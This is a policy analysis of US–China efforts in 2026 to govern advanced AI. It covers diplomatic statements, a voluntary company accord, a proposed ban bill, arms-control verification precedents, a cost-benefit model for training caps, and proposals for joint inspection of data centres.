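Many people with power over AI spoke in 2026 about controlling it, but they put little in writing.

| Month | Event | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement signed by over 1,200 AI company employees | Nothing |
| September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Matching announcements by both governments | Talks and a means of communication |
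| September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | One page signed by six companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| November | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Spoken account by the US Treasury Secretary | No published terms |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council announcing the September agreement in almost the same words, but they differed on the name of the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text still called it "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the agreement's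 incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about almost any incident without breaking its promise.

American officials have been careful to limit what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States also rejected global governance of AI at a February summit in India, where Kratsios led the American delegation, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On the day he met Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Yet that same week his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United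 States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as an early sign that the administration's public statements and private diplomacy don't fully match. The two positions are compatible, though, if Washington objects only to an international regulator and accepts a channel for reporting incidents.

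Xi's public statements are friendlier to cooperation but no more specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the November talks in Shenzhen, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it includes no limits or inspections. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But China has also endorsed non-binding, American-backed G20 principles that favour light regulation and advise against new regulatory agencies, so the two governments may be closer than their speeches suggest.

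The understanding on military AI is vaguer still. The day after the talks, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions.

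### Legislatures, armed forces and intelligence agencies

An American president can make a political agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. A treaty would last longer, but 34 of the 100 senators could block it. Congress would probably also have to pass laws to make companies admit foreign inspectors. China's leaders face less risk of a treaty being blocked, because the legislature's Standing Committee, which ratifies treaties, is unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leaders support.

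Some American legislators would go further than any diplomat has proposed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. But a law that bound only American developers would not satisfy anyone whose main fear is that China would keep developing advanced AI.

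In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading AI companies to agree among themselves on how to pace development. Such an agreement would not need Senate approval, but it would leave out Chinese developers unless they chose to join.

Legislators often listen to the armed forces. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial test ban only on the condition that the United States keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improve its monitoring. President Kennedy promised to do so, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. These concessions allowed the arms race to continue underground, where the United States conducted about 700 more tests.

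Armed forces and intelligence agencies could ask for similar promises before they supported an AI agreement. They might want classified data centres exempted, chips held in reserve in case the agreement collapsed, and more money to monitor the other side. The exemption would be the most damaging, because a government could move a forbidden training run to an exempt site. More money for monitoring would be much safer and would be useful even if negotiations failed.

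Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules on weapons, so negotiators would probably find it easier to start by persuading the armed forces to accept a cap on large training runs.

### Companies and the public

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, although the statement is sometimes described as a call to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

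Employees can't commit their employers, but OpenAI went further than most companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the world might one day need to pace AI progress.

The White House Accord commits the companies themselves, but only to policing their own work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the signatories already disagree with the administration about how much more to do. Amodei called it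 "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord could still help an international agreement, because companies used to outside auditors may accept foreign inspectors more readily.

The companies have a commercial reason to prefer an enforced limit to a voluntary one. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral rules that apply to every competitor and a way to check that the others have slowed down too. But those rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet heavy requirements for testing and verification. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told the UN Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI. Companies like Hugging Face might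 support a limit on the largest training runs but oppose one low enough to affect their own work.

The American public seems willing to accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In a poll of 2,000 adults later that year, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The Future of Life Institute commissioned that poll and also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its open letter calling for a ban had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

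These polls are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they may seem. Someone can want safety rules without wanting Chinese inspectors in an American data centre or higher prices for AI services, and opponents of an agreement would raise both objections. Senators rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 even though polls showed most Americans supported it.

### The case against enforceable limits

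Critics of enforceable limits can accept that AI may be harmful and still argue that an agreement would have large drawbacks even if it worked, and larger ones if it failed.

The leading state would lose the most from an agreement. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If both countries obeyed a training cap, the United States would give up an advantage that China didn't have. If China secretly broke the cap, the United States might find out too late, because a lead of a few months could disappear while inspectors were still arguing about the evidence.

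Distrust makes that loss seem more likely. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance's reply when he was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for AI talks to fear of falling behind, and expected more restrictions on Chinese companies. The United States gave them some reason for suspicion by tightening its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

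An inspectorate could also become dangerous. To enforce a strict agreement, governments might read developers' code, watch researchers, and install chips that can't run without permission. A later government could use the same powers against political opponents or to favour certain companies. Even Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think an unrestricted race would create more.

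The last harm would fall on people who never hear about it. If a more capable model would have led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a three-year delay would mean 300,000 more deaths. Nobody could identify the victims, so politicians might give them too little weight. IFP, an American think tank, makes a similar point about growth and new medicines in its assessment of "Pacing the Frontier". IFP finds some evidence that AI companies are getting closer to automating their own research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

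A simple inequality shows why these critics need different answers. Let p be the probability that unrestricted development leads to disaster, H the harm it would do, and v the share of that risk that the agreement would remove. B is the value of the benefits that the agreement would delay or prevent. Finally, q is the probability that a rival would cheat successfully, and L is the loss if it did. The agreement is worth accepting if:

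vpH > B + qL

Suppose that H = 1,000, L = 50, B = 12 and v = 50%, in arbitrary units.

| Government | p | q | Value of reduced risk | Cost | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI, trusts the monitoring | 5% | 20% | 25 | 22 | Yes |
| Worried about AI, distrusts the monitoring | 5% | 40% | 25 | 32 | No |
| Thinks disaster unlikely | 1% | 20% | 5 | 22 | No |

Better monitoring could persuade the second government, since halving q would reduce its costs to 22. It could not persuade the third, because even an agreement that removed all the risk, with no chance of cheating, would cost that government 12 and be worth only 10 to it.

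To persuade the third government, supporters would need either stronger evidence of danger or an agreement under which it would lose less. IFP prefers the second option, and would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that seem likely to cause severe harm, and only after they passed an agreed threshold. Companies would then move chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing models to use. If this reduced B from 12 to 4, and monitoring was good enough to raise v to 80% and cut q to 5%, the third government would gain 8 from the agreement and lose 6.5.

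The objections about surveillance and forgone benefits are strongest against a low limit like the one in the draft treaty, because it would affect many developers and much useful research. They are much weaker against requiring advance notice of the few largest training runs. The fear of losing a lead is harder to answer, because any effective limit holds back the leader.

### What could joint testing achieve?

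In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, although scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic signal. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its main test site and measure a nuclear explosion there. Negotiators then agreed on new verification rules, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

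Countries can also test verification methods long before they have a treaty to verify. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the full test ban. The Senate still rejected that treaty in 1999. Joint verification tests can settle a technical argument, and that helped in 1990 because relations were improving and leaders wanted the earlier treaty. But they can't persuade a senator who thinks the country may need to resume nuclear tests.

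The two governments could run a similar experiment on AI. Each would set aside a small data centre with no classified work and let the other side install its monitoring equipment. The host would run both permitted and forbidden jobs without revealing which were which. Afterwards, a separate team would try to extract the host's secrets from the inspection records. The governments would learn how well the equipment detects violations and how much it leaks, the two things they disagree about in Daley's loop.

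Even a successful trial would leave room for argument. If inspectors caught 48 of 50 forbidden jobs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%. But politicians would then be arguing about a measured range instead of assumptions that suited each side.

American and Chinese researchers have begun laying the groundwork for verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The 12 researchers include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Their cooperation shows that experts from both countries can discuss verification together,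 although they don't speak for their governments. They write that practical arrangements still need more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

Money would speed this up. IFP wants the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to lead a consortium with industry that would build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but it wants tighter controls on chips for China as well, to extend the American lead. Washington might want both, but the chip controls would give Beijing more reason to suspect that the verification work was also meant to hold China back.

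### Starting with small promises

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese heads of state. By December 2026 the two leaders had described a shared wish for human control but had not published it as a declaration with agreed terms.

Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with promises all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. Such a ban would be easy to sign but, like other rules on how people use finished models, very hard to check. A promise to give notice of large training runs would be a better first test of verification, because other governments could compare the notices with what they saw at the largest data centres.

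The incident channel could come first if the two governments made it more specific. They could agree on a few kinds of incident that always require a call, such as an AI system breaking into computers in the other country, and practise using the channel before an emergency. Practice matters because a government may refuse to talk during a crisis. Beijing declined a call in February 2023, when the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

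Small steps are weak evidence that a state would keep a harder promise, and they take time. IFP notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If they are even roughly right, an agreement that took as long as the 1974 limit on nuclear tests would come far too late.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that states could save time by building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if the political will appeared. For example, inspectors might at first only count chips at a few sites, but the agreement would already allow them to install network taps after a serious incident. Governments might find this easier to accept than immediate limits because they would still decide whether to go further, though this also means that any of them could later refuse.

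### What could supporters offer in return?

Countries with few AI chips have little reason to help police a limit that mainly protects the countries ahead in AI. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI.

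An agreement that offered these countries nothing would leave them to choose between foreign inspectors and Chinese technology. Shared data centres, free safety testing and help with cyber defence would give them a reason to join. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that Washington and Beijing disagree about the role of bodies like the UN, so the form of the agreement matters too. A two-member council like the one in the draft treaty might suit American officials who reject global governance, but it would be awkward for the Chinese government, which claims to speak for the developing world.

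China wants chips, and Roytburg reports that looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States could offer to sell China more chips if they went to declared data centres with monitoring equipment that both sides had examined. China would gain computing power, and the United States would know where the chips were and have some assurance about their use. American critics would object that this would help a rival catch up, so the offer would make sense only alongside a limit on what both countries could train.

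The offer will also lose value as China makes more of its own chips. In November Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, Washington still has something to trade, but it would probably get more monitoring in return now than once Chinese factories catch up.
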